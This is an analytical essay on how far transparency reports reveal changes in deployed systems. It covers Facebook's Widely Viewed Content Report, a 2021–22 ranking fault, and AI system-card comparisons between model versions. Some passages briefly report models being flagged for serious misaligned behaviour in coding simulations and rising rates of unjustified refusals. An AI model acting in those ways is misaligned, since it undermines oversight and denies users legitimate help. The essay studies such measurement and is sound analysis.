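# What voluntary transparency reports from AI companies can and cannot reveal about behaviour change

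## The reports, and what counts as a change in behaviour

Companies that run social media feeds, chatbots and other AI systems publish regular reports on them. Some list what users saw most, some describe how a new model performed in tests before release, and some assess the risks a service poses to society. Regulators, researchers and journalists read these reports for evidence about the systems, and often for evidence that the systems have changed. For example, if the rate of harmful answers fell from one version to the next, they may infer that the newer version behaves better. Whether that inference holds depends on how the company produced the figure and on what "change" means for a product whose users, rules and software all change at once.

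### Three kinds of report

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes reports for the general public on the content that people see. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) ranks the web domains, links, pages and posts that reached the most accounts in Facebook's main feed in the United States. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) includes the prevalence of several kinds of content that break the platform's rules, meaning the estimated share of all views that go to each kind. Meta released both reports every quarter until the end of 2025 and now releases them twice a year, with the figures still split by quarter.

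AI developers publish model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards, while a system card also covers the product around the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards for their models, Google favours model cards, and Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" that serve the same purpose. The readers are business customers, outside researchers and, increasingly, regulators. Developers publish cards when they release models, and releases have become frequent. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

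The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires systemic risk assessments. Every year, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how they contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. Nineteen services published the first round in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added three more services to the list of those covered (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law firm Slaughter and May now puts the total at 28 (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). These three additions have until January 2027 to comply. For ChatGPT, the duties apply to the search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

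### How voluntary the reports are

Whether a report is voluntary is a matter of degree, because a company can be free to decide some things about it and not others: whether to publish it, what to measure, which evidence to show and how to word it. Calling the first two kinds voluntary and the DSA assessments compulsory is therefore a simplification.

Meta decides all four for its list of most-viewed content, though the law has some influence even there. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the DSA's reporting timetable as a reason for the move to half-yearly releases. Cards for AI models fall between voluntary and required. In late 2025, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) still described AI documentation as "largely voluntary", but Anthropic now maintains a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose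 AI. The DSA requires companies to publish but leaves them most of the other choices. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that in the first round each platform and auditor had largely used its own approach, and that specific metrics were scarce. A legal duty of this kind guarantees that a document will exist next year, but not that it will contain a figure anyone can compare with this year's.

### The deployed system and its behaviour

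Someone who types a question into a chatbot does not reach a bare model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe what answers as a configuration that the provider puts together at the moment of the request. Its layers are:

- the model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's own message;
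- retrieval and tools, which fetch documents or web pages or carry out actions;
- classifiers and filters that block some requests or answers;
- inference settings, such as how much randomness the model uses;
- routing, which decides which model or server handles a request, together with the serving software and hardware underneath.

A "deployed system" is everything that shapes what users get, such as a feed's ranking rules and its tools for removing posts. A model's weights are only one part of it, so a company can change the product without changing them. For example, Anthropic's September card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but are different deployed systems. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

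A behaviour change is a change in what a deployed system does with the same inputs. The inputs include everything the system receives, such as the conversation so far, attached files and, for a feed, the pool of available posts and the user's past clicks. Most chatbots generate text with some randomness, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that behaviour has changed. The comparison has to be between distributions of outputs. If S(y | x) is the probability that the system returns output y to input x, then behaviour has changed between two dates if S(y | x) differs between them for at least some inputs.

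An experiment from autumn 2026 illustrates the definition. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes asking several chatbots the same questions in two runs a day for a month. Halfway through, the French company Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface and dropped the separate option for longer reasoning. Mistral's average comment on a presidential action grew from 30.8 to 89.5 characters, and its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Its answers also became more consistent, with the typical gap between two runs shrinking from 0.66 to 0.46. Mistral does not state which model the new reasoning option uses. Nobody outside the company can tell which layer caused these changes, but the definition counts them as a change in behaviour regardless.

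### How a rate can move while the system stands still

Reports rarely give S(y | x). They give a rate over some large body of use or tests, and a rate mixes the system's behaviour with the inputs it happened to meet:

R = Σₓ p(x) · f(x)

Here R is the reported rate, x is a type of input, p(x) is the share of use involving that type, and f(x) is the rate at which the system produces the counted output for that type. The formula comes from software reliability engineering. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a version of it to argue that two people can run the same program and see very different failure rates.

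Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of hard requests and 1% of easy ones, and hard requests make up 10% of use. The overall failure rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%. Over the next half-year many casual users join, and hard requests fall to 5% of use, so the rate drops to 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%. The company can truthfully report that its failure rate fell by about a third, even though the chatbot still fails on 20% of hard requests and 1% of easy ones.

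The effect can be larger with real scores. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. The model would score 87% on a workload that was nine-tenths easier material and 73% on an even split.

It helps to separate the two sources of movement. Between an earlier date 0 and a later date 1,

R₁ − R₀ = Σₓ (p₁(x) − p₀(x)) · f₀(x) + Σₓ p₁(x) · (f₁(x) − f₀(x))

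The first sum is the part due to changed use, and the second is the part due to changed results on the same types of input. In the chatbot example, the second sum is zero, so changed use accounts for the whole fall of 0.95 points.

Even the second sum does not measure behaviour alone, for two reasons. First, a "type" of input covers many different inputs, and the mix can change. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Second, a person or program must decide which outputs count. If c(y) is 1 for an output that the judge counts and 0 otherwise, then f(x) = Σ_y S(y | x) · c(y), so f can change because c changed, as when a stricter reviewer finds more failures in the same answers.

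So a published rate can reflect at least three things besides behaviour: what users ask, where the company draws the line, and what content comes in from elsewhere. The last matters most for feeds, where people's exposure to some kind of content depends on how much of it others post. In Meta's enforcement report for the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, "due to real world events". If both explanations are right, the nudity figure reflects a change in the deployed system and the violence figure a change in its input, but readers could not have worked this out from the figures alone.

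Capability also differs from behaviour, because it is what a system can do at its best rather than what it does. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and therefore the same capabilities, but they respond differently to a sensitive biology request.

### From "the figure moved" to "the system changed"

Take a figure that has moved by more than sampling error. To conclude from it that the deployed system behaves differently, a reader needs five premises:

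1. The system that the company measured is the system that it serves to users.
2. The measure stayed the same.
3. The company chose the cases in the same way both times.
4. The company would have published the figure whatever it showed.
5. Changes in use are ruled out as the cause.

The formula shows why these premises are sufficient. If the mix of inputs and the way of counting stay the same, R can change only if S has changed. The premise about publication makes it less likely that a change in R is due to luck, and the premise about the measured system ensures that S describes the product people use, not a laboratory copy.

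For AI developers, the hardest thing for an outsider to confirm is which system was measured. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their models through an API, the interface other programs use to call a model. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering a call was the one described in the safety document.

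Measurement methods change more often than readers might expect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) noted that nudity prevalence on Instagram "appeared to increase", from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, because better-trained reviewers were labelling the samples differently. It also said that AI tools would help to measure prevalence from the next reports onward. The fall in nudity on Facebook described above appeared in the very next report, so a change in measurement could account for some of it. Meta credits enforcement alone and may be right, but language models took on more of the enforcement in the same period that AI was due to start helping with measurement.

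The right choice of test cases depends on the purpose of the test. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, which favours difficult and suspicious cases, from testing that estimates how often failures will occur in ordinary use. If a developer adds every prompt that broke the last model to its test set, scores will drop even if quality has not. Running both versions on the same tasks avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A change in users cannot explain that difference, but it may not be the same for customers, whose tasks and settings differ from those inside OpenAI.

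The publication premise is about selection effects, the distortions that arise when what a company publishes depends on the results. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures of a system that has not changed, and treats a movement as real if chance would produce it only one time in twenty. There is a 64% chance that at least one measure will pass this test. If the report includes only that measure, readers will see what looks like a solid trend even though the system is the same.

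When one of the premises fails, the figure stops being evidence of change. It does not become evidence that the system stayed the same.

That conclusion needs its own argument, and people tend to draw it too easily from a flat line. The same five premises apply, because a change in the measure or the mix of users can cancel out a change in behaviour as well as imitate one. Suppose that in the chatbot example hard requests again fall to 5% of use, but the failure rate on them rises from 20% to 39%. The overall rate is 0.05 × 39% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.9%, the same as at the start, even though the system now fails almost twice as often on hard requests. Something roughly similar happened in Meta's figures. Violent content on Facebook made up 0.19–0.20% of views in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta says that in between, an adjustment to its detection technology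 pushed the figure down and world events pushed it back up.

A flat figure also has to come from a measure sensitive enough to register the change in question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a Claude model's answers in June and August under one fixed model identifier. One component of the bias under study halved while a closely related one held exactly, and the paper warns that "a single summary statistic can hide drift entirely". (Drift is behaviour change that builds up or happens without an announcement.)

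### Three hard cases

A system's behaviour has not changed if the same inputs would still produce the same distribution of outputs, however far the published rate has moved because its users changed. This test is harder to apply to systems that learn from their users. If a feed shows someone more football because they clicked on football, its behaviour has not changed, because the clicks are part of the input. But when the company retrains the ranking model on everyone's clicks, the same user with the same history may get a different feed. That is a behaviour change, even though users caused it and no engineer intended it.

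When a company redefines what counts as a violation, its behaviour changes only if it uses the new definition in its filters or removal decisions, because it then treats the same post differently. If only the people who label samples use the definition, measured prevalence changes but users see the same content as before. Meta announced a rule that affects removals in March 2026, when it said it would remove QAnon and Antifa content that appears together with signals of a threat. A rewritten policy usually applies to both labelling and filtering, so a broader rule can raise measured prevalence in the same months in which the platform removes more.

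A change to the system prompt alone can count as a behaviour change, because users interact with the model and its prompt together. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled harmful requests, with no change to the weights. A company can make such a change in an afternoon. It can also be a silent update, a change that affects users and that the company does not disclose with a named version and a date. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a probable example. In October 2025 researchers repeatedly gave xAI's Grok 4 a prompt built on ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and the web version returned validation scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later the scores ranged from 70 to 75. xAI documented no new version, and the only hint was a post, which Elon Musk shared, about an update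 to Grok's system prompts. Through the API the average was 24.8 on both occasions, so anyone testing Grok only there would have found no change.

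## What Facebook's most-viewed-content report shows about its feed

Meta takes the figures in its *Widely Viewed Content Report* from the feed that people use, so it is easy to accept the first of the five premises, that the company measured the system it serves. The premise about changes in use is much harder to accept, because Meta publishes only the combined result of what people post and how Facebook ranks it.

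### How Meta compiles it

Meta includes the posts that it recommends to people, and leaves out advertisements and everything outside the main feed, such as Marketplace. Besides its lists of domains, links, Pages and posts, which have 20 places each, it publishes a table that splits all views in the quarter by where the posts came from. (A Page is the public profile of a business, celebrity or news outlet.)

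Meta counts a view when a post covers at least half of the screen for at least a quarter of a second. The lists rank by viewers rather than views, so someone who sees the same post seven times counts once. When people reshare a post, Meta credits the original. Links count only if they produce a preview, and links in comments do not count.

Small counting rules can change which sites appear in the report. Meta treats each subdomain as a separate site, so Giphy, a library of animated images, took five of the 20 places on the domain list in the second quarter of 2026. Each of its five servers reached about 60 million accounts. Nobody outside the company checks the numbers. In December 2024 Meta wrote that it was considering how to set up external validation, and the current guide to the report still has the same sentence.

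Facebook, as the company was then called, published the first edition in August 2021. The New York Times reported that it had shelved one for the previous quarter. Journalists often judged what was popular on Facebook by using CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that counted likes, comments and shares. Conservative commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly ranked highest by that measure, and Engadget described the new report as Facebook's rebuttal. In the launch post, *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, Anna Stepanov, then a director of product management, wrote that the content most people see is not necessarily the content that gets the most engagement, and that many of the most-viewed Pages dealt with pets, cooking and family. She also presented the report as a way for Facebook to hold itself accountable.

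Her point about engagement was sound, since a post can reach many people who never react to it. But Facebook designed the report to settle an argument about what is popular, not to help outsiders detect a change in ranking.

### What happened to the feed between 2021 and 2026

The table of sources is the most useful part for anyone interested in change, because it covers every view in the feed. For the second quarter of 2021, Stepanov put friends and family at 57% of views and posts with links at under 13%. Two articles reproduce the figures for the following winter: Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Report Reveals Most Popular Posts and Pages* and Search Engine Journal's *Facebook’s Most Widely Viewed Links Dominated By Spam* (2022). Beside Meta's latest numbers they look like this:

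| Share of US feed views | Q2 2021 | Q4 2021 | Q1 2022 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 57% | 51.1% | 49.1% | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Groups joined | – | 19.7% | 20.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Pages followed, later "public follower" | – | 16.1% | 15.7% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Unconnected posts | – | 10.7% | 11.7% | 39.0% | 36.6% |
| Other | – | about 2.4% | 3% | 12.8% | 13.8% |

Unconnected posts come from sources the user has not chosen to follow, which in practice means Facebook's recommendations. Their share has more than tripled since late 2021, while the share from friends has fallen by well over half.

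Some of the fall in the friends row may come from relabelling. In December 2024, Meta's guide still listed the categories "friends and people followed" and "Pages followed". The current categories are "friends followed" and "public follower". If a user follows a journalist's personal profile but isn't her friend, the journalist's posts may have moved from the friends row to the public-follower row. Meta attributes the new name to an internal change in how it tracks public following, and says the change did not affect how users viewed content.

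Even the largest possible effect would leave the friends share below 57%. If every public-follower view in 2026 would have counted under friends in 2021, the friends share would be 35.0% rather than 20.2%. Adding all of "other", which Meta describes only as less common products, such as Events, and logging discrepancies, would bring it to 48.8%. Both assumptions are far too generous, since followed Pages were already counted separately in late 2021, at about 16% of views.

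A post can also fit two categories at once, as when a friend posts in a Group that the user has joined. Meta assigns each post to the first match in a fixed order: recommended content, friends, Pages or public followers, Groups, unconnected posts, other. The order is the same in the 2024 and 2026 guides, so it cannot explain any change in the figures between them. It is less clear whether Meta used this order for the first report, because the company added a section on data methodology only in November 2021. If Meta once checked for friends before recommendations, a friend's post that Facebook also recommended would have changed category when the order changed. The definition of a view may also have changed. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook’s First-Ever Report On Most Viewed Content* described a view as an appearance on the screen for any length of time, rather than for a quarter of a second,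 but Meta's change log doesn't list such a revision and the article may have been imprecise. Unless people scrolled in a very unusual way, that difference is unlikely to account for much of a 37-point fall.

So the mix of posts in the feed changed, but the table cannot show whether Facebook's system began treating the same inputs differently. If people's friends post less, a ranking system with fixed rules will fill the gap with other posts, most likely recommended ones.

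Other evidence makes it very likely that the system changed too. *Widely Viewed Content Report, Fourth Quarter 2021* (Stepanov, 2022) dates the US launch of Reels, Facebook's short videos, to late September 2021. In Meta's *Quarterly Integrity Update Press Call* (2022), a reporter asked about Mark Zuckerberg's new strategy of turning the feed into a "discovery engine", and the company's head of integrity replied that his teams were working with the people building these new products. Someone who already knew about the strategy could use the table to see how far it had gone, but the table alone was not enough to tell a new strategy from a fall in posting.

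### The disappearance of links

The share of views going to posts with links fell from 14.6% in the last quarter of 2021 to 1.1% in the second quarter of 2026, but Meta changed how it counted links during this period. It used to count a link whenever someone saw a post that contained one, even if it was buried in the text. Stepanov (2022) announced in *Widely Viewed Content Report, First Quarter 2022* that a link would have to produce a preview to be counted. Meta published lists under both rules for that quarter and dropped the old rule in the next.

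That is good practice, but the narrower count may never have affected the overall percentage in the table. According to the change log, the new rule applies to the sections on links and domains, and the glossary still defines a post with a link as any post that includes an external link.

The new definition can explain only part of the decline. For the second quarter of 2022, the first that relied on the new definition alone, Social Media Today quoted Meta's figure of 90.2% of views without a link, which leaves 9.8% with one. Even if the new definition caused the entire drop from 14.6% to 9.8%, the share later fell steadily to 1.1%. Nieman Lab gave a figure of 7.5% for the end of 2022, and Social Media Today gave one that works out at 2.1% for the end of 2024.

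The cause of the fall in the share of views going to posts with links is harder to determine from Meta's figures. Company data from 2022, cited by Nieman Lab, showed that more than 90% of views of news articles on Facebook were of links that the publishers had posted themselves. If those publishers posted fewer links, or moved them into the comments, where Meta does not count them, the share would fall even if the ranking did not change.

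*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses data that Meta did not select for a report. It compares 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations with about 400,000 posts from 21 other pages. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose. If people had just lost interest in Facebook, reactions should have fallen for both groups. Reactions are only a proxy for views, and 21 pages make a small comparison group, but a gap that wide is difficult to explain unless Facebook was showing people less news. The study attributes the fall to Meta's decision to rank news and political content lower. The *Widely Viewed Content Report* showed links vanishing over the same years, but its change log covers only Meta's counting methods and does not mention that decision.

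Meta's description of the feed no longer matches its figures. The company introduces the 2026 figures by saying that "by far, the most common experience in Feed" for Americans is to see posts without links from friends or from Groups they have joined. In the second quarter, their shares were 19.9% and 14.5%, or 34.4% together, compared with 36.5% for unconnected posts without links. The gap was wider in the first quarter, at 33.0% against 38.8%. The statement would have been true in late 2021, when the figures were 67.1% and 7.7%, so Meta may have carried it over from an older edition. Anyone who read only the introductions would have missed the largest change in the feed in five years.

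### Why the lists say little about the rest of the feed

The top-20 lists get most of the press coverage but are much weaker evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the top 20 posts accounted for about 0.03% of views, the top 20 links for 0.003%, the top 20 domains for about 0.3% and the top 20 Pages for about 1.6%. The last post on the list reached 21.8 million accounts, so a post that 20 million Americans saw would not have appeared.

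Suppose posts by local charities made up 5% of views on Facebook, and Facebook halved their reach. One in 40 views across the whole feed would go to something else, but the list of most-viewed posts would stay the same unless a local charity's post had been popular enough to make it.

The lists can also change a lot without any indication of why. Eleven of the 20 most-viewed Pages in the second quarter of 2026 had not been in the top 20 three months earlier. David J Harris Jr., a political commentator, was the new number one with 139.4 million viewers, and other arrivals included the Hodgetwins, Newsmax and The Other 98%, which all post a lot about politics. Netflix, the NFL and 5-Minute Crafts dropped out. Facebook may have begun to rank political posts higher, or these Pages may have posted more as the midterm elections approached, or had a few hits. Readers can't tell which explanation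 is right, because Meta gives each Page's viewer total but not how many posts it took to reach it.

National averages also don't show how much individual feeds differ. An unconnected share of 36.6% could mean that recommendations make up a little over a third of everyone's feed, or that they make up 60% for half of users and about 13% for the other half. Stepanov said in 2021 that Facebook would eventually include more international data, but five years later the report still covers only the United States.

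### Viewers against views

In 2021, The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, tested Facebook's choice to rank by number of viewers. It used data from 1,315 members of Citizen Browser, its panel of Facebook users paid to share their feeds automatically. The data came from July to September that year, the quarter covered by Facebook's second report. The Markup's software opened Facebook on each panellist's account an average of 2.6 times a day and saved roughly the first 40 posts. The reporters then ranked domains by how many panellists had seen a link to them, and separately by how many times those links had appeared.

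YouTube came first by both measures, but the order changed a lot further down. When The Markup counted appearances, The Daily Wire, a conservative news and opinion site, rose 135 places to ninth, and The Western Journal, another conservative site, rose 196 places to 13th. Sites that aren't conservative also rose, including MSNBC by 52 places and BuzzFeed by 39.

The published tables show that The Western Journal made the biggest jump because its links appeared many times in relatively few people's feeds. It ranked 209th by number of panellists. PayPal ranked 189th with 130 panellists, so The Western Journal can have reached no more than 130, or about one in ten. Its links appeared 5,205 times, which is at least 40 times per person on average. Amazon, which ranked third by number of panellists, appeared about 14 times per person. In a more extreme individual case, The Markup found that Newsmax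 articles had appeared 1,065 times in the feed of a 58-year-old woman in New Mexico, who counts as one viewer under Facebook's method.

A panel of this size has limits. When at most 130 people have seen a site, a few heavy readers can raise its rank a lot. The software recorded what was at the top of the feed at each check, whether or not the panellist saw it, and counted a post again if it was still there at the next check. It captured only public posts. The Markup compared its panel's results with Facebook's list and found 19 of Facebook's 20 domains among its own top 39. The exception was PayPal, probably because people shared those links in private posts. For the domains on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.41, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Markup calls that "very strong", which is too strong a description. The correlation is enough to suggest that the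 panel's feeds broadly resembled the nation's, but exact ranks, such as The Daily Wire's ninth place, are unreliable.

Meta did not dispute the analysis and declined to answer specific questions. Its spokesperson, Ariana Anthony, said that the report was meant to show what the most people see, "not the content that is posted most frequently". This doesn't quite meet the point, because The Markup had counted how often links appeared in people's feeds, not how often anyone posted them. Still, reach is a legitimate thing to rank by, and Meta says openly that it does so. The problem is that it publishes no second list by views, although it already counts views to calculate its percentages. (Facebook encourages its own advertisers to think about how often each person sees a message.)

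The study covers a single quarter, so it is not evidence that the ranking had changed. It does establish that one kind of change would not appear in the lists. If Facebook started to show every Western Journal reader twice as many of the site's articles, its number of viewers and its place in the list would stay the same.

### Reading the quality of the top posts

A second outside group, the Integrity Institute, took Meta's lists as given and assessed the content on them. The nonprofit, whose members have worked on safety at technology companies, checks whether the accounts behind the top content are open about who they are, produce their own material, avoid coordinated networks and follow Facebook's rules. Its first analysis found that most of the top posts of 2021 failed this assessment and that quality had declined sharply over the year, Seitz reported in the Daily Dot.

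Publishing the list has had practical results. In the first quarter of 2022, a site called alltrendytees.com supplied the ninth most-viewed link, with over 33 million views. The Institute was able to flag the site because the list was public, and Meta says in its *Widely Viewed Content Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) that it then investigated. Meta used the post to describe foreign spammers who market to Americans.

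The Institute's best-known figure comes from the next edition. Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* found that 17.5% of the top content broke Facebook's rules, up from 10% a quarter earlier. Most of the rule-breaking content came from inauthentic networks, groups of accounts that hide who runs them. The share of top content that failed at least one check rose from 63.75% to 67.5%. Ten of the 13 videos among the top posts came from other platforms.

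The percentages behind the rise from 10% to 17.5% do not seem to have the same base. Allen writes that two misleading links made up 5% of the top content in the second quarter, which implies 40 items in all. For the first quarter he gives a misinformation rate of 1.25%, which requires at least 80 items. On those numbers, the rule-breaking items went from about eight out of 80 to seven out of 40. Allen nonetheless calls the two quarters comparable, though he asks Meta for longer lists because 20 entries are too few to be statistically meaningful.

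A single spammer can also greatly affect the result. In the first quarter of 2022, one domain supplied six of the 20 top links under the new counting rule. Those six links drew 112.2 million views in total before Facebook blocked the domain. Some of the labels also involve judgment. One of the two links that Allen classed as misinformation was an article about a study of sudden infant death syndrome. Apart from an overstated headline, the article contained nothing false, but it spread through posts claiming that scientists had found the cause.

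According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022), the top content no longer included any policy violations, and changes to ranking had reduced views of problematic content. Integrity Institute's *Analyses of Facebook’s Widely Viewed Content Reports*, however, records little change in the number of listed posts that fail basic media literacy checks. In Integrity Institute's *Our analysis of Facebook's WVC Report for Q3 2022* (2022), Allen adds that one entry was probably part of a scheme that hid a page full of advertisements behind a clean one, and that Groups connected to an earlier network were rebuilding with hacked accounts.

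Both accounts can be largely right, since a post can be anonymous and copied without breaking a rule. Neither gives much evidence that the feed as a whole improved. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) says that the company uses findings from the report to guide its ranking and policies. A company that knows it will publish its 20 most-viewed posts has good reason to scrutinize the posts likely to make the list. This is useful because those posts reach tens of millions of people, but it also means that the most-viewed posts can get cleaner while the other 99.97% of views stay the same.

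### The ranking fault of 2021–22

A fault in Facebook's ranking system provides a direct test of the report, because the feed's behaviour changed for months and the cause is now known. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (31 March 2022) described an internal document about the fault. Facebook normally demotes certain posts, leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. In October 2021 engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly marked as unreliable were being shown to more people instead of fewer, and their views rose by as much as 30%. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The surge faded after a few weeks and then came back several times, until engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

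According to the document, up to half of feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks". That does not mean that half of what people saw was harmful. Meta's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, confirmed the incident and said that the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", with small and temporary effects on its internal metrics. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) reported that he also said the fault had affected "only a very small number of views", because most posts are not candidates for demotion. Both descriptions can be true, since a fault can reach half of all views and alter only a few of them. Meta did not publish figures showing how many views were altered.

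Facebook's feed handled the same post from the same account differently in November than it would have in September. By the definition used here, this was a behaviour change, and it was drift because nobody announced it.

Meta's announcements for the two affected quarters do not mention the fault. Stepanov's post on the last quarter of 2021 went out while the fault was still active, and the only change it lists since the previous report is the arrival of Reels. Her post on the first quarter of 2022 came out in May, two months after the repair and several weeks after The Verge's story. The change log and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Q1 2022* (2022) do not mention the fault either. In the press call that month, a reporter asked about a different bug, which had caused Facebook to take down posts that broke no rules.

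A YouTube video that fact-checkers had rated false was the fourth most-viewed link of the quarter. In the May post, Stepanov wrote that Facebook had responded with warnings and reduced the link's distribution, and that it would probably have reached more people otherwise. She may be right about that link, but the demotion system was failing on and off that quarter until 11 March, and readers needed to know that to judge her claim.

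The published figures almost certainly could not have revealed the fault. The table sorts posts by who shared them, so a post from an unreliable account goes into the same row whether Facebook demotes it or promotes it. Between the two quarters, the friends row fell from 51.1% to 49.1% and the unconnected row rose from 10.7% to 11.7%, which fits the longer trend. A list of top posts would have shown the surge only if one of the affected posts had gained enough reach from it to pass tens of millions of viewers.

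An audit did not help either, because it tested whether Meta had calculated its enforcement metrics according to its stated criteria, not whether the ranking worked. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm EY concluded that the company had fairly stated those metrics for October to December 2021, when the fault was already active. One enforcement figure did worsen, with nudity rising from 0.03% to 0.04% of Facebook views in the first quarter of 2022. Meta blamed spammers who had posted large numbers of videos. That may be the whole explanation, but the fault had stopped Facebook from demoting probable nudity, among other things, and the company did not say whether it had ruled out the fault as a cause.

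## What system cards show about differences between versions

Meta's figures come from real users, whose posts and habits change from quarter to quarter. An AI developer can avoid that problem by giving an old model and a new one the same questions. But the results show how the models behave in a test, not in daily use, and the developer writes the test, runs it and decides how to describe the outcome.

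### How the cards grew

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Every trained model would come with a short document giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people, so that a good average could not hide poor results for some of them. One of the paper's two example cards already compared two versions of a model, a classifier for toxic comments. Tests on artificial sentences that differed only in the words for identities showed that the newer version treated the groups more evenly.

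A general chatbot does thousands of jobs where that classifier did one, and the cards have grown longer as a result, though unevenly. In April 2025 Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, some time after releasing the model, and Fortune reported that the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston found its safety information "meager". Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages by the count of the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and the September card for their successors has over 200. Google now publishes both long and short reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, while its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is a single web page that refers readers to the previous model's card for the architecture, training data and safety policies.

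### How three developers compare a model with its predecessor

Anthropic puts older models in the same tables as the new one. The September card gives most safety results for five models in two set-ups: the bare model through the API, and the model on claude.ai with its system prompt. Most of the figures have margins of error, and the company's policy experts also read the transcripts and describe what changed.

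Whether a new model looks better or worse can depend on which predecessor it is compared with. In Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. The comparison with Opus 5 also differs between two tests of misuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests, against 83.6% for Opus 5, but it refused 85.7% of malicious requests to operate a computer, against 93.8% for Opus 5.

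Anthropic released its latest models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In one exercise described in their system card, experts used Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems in biology. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would have crossed its danger threshold. The complaint is fair, because readers who can see the direction of change between versions still need a threshold fixed in advance to know whether the new level matters.

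Besides simulating coding tasks, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests taken from real use and from people who deliberately attacked the model. It found that Astra handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. Requests from real use are more realistic than invented ones, but the way a developer selects them can skew the comparison. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of all requests and that their failures are unrelated. If the developer builds its test from requests that the old model failed, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on about 10%. The new model would look ten times safer, although the two are equally safe overall.

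In the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind gives results only as percentage-point changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Policy violations in text fell by 0.4 points, unjustified refusals rose by 1.1, and violations in multilingual tests rose by 5.4. The company calls the last result a slight regression. Without a starting level, readers can't tell whether "slight" is fair. A rise from 2% to 7.4% would more than triple the rate, whereas a rise from 30% to 35.4% would increase it by less than a fifth. The table also has no margins of error.

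Google adds that staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This suggests that few of the violations were serious, but false alarms explain the increase only if they were more common for the new model than for the old one, and Google gives no counts. For the gravest dangers, such as help with weapons, Google relied on its tests of the predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It judged that 3.8 had no meaningful new capabilities in these areas and was therefore unlikely to reach any danger threshold. The card offers no comparison of the two models on these dangers.

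### One table, step by step

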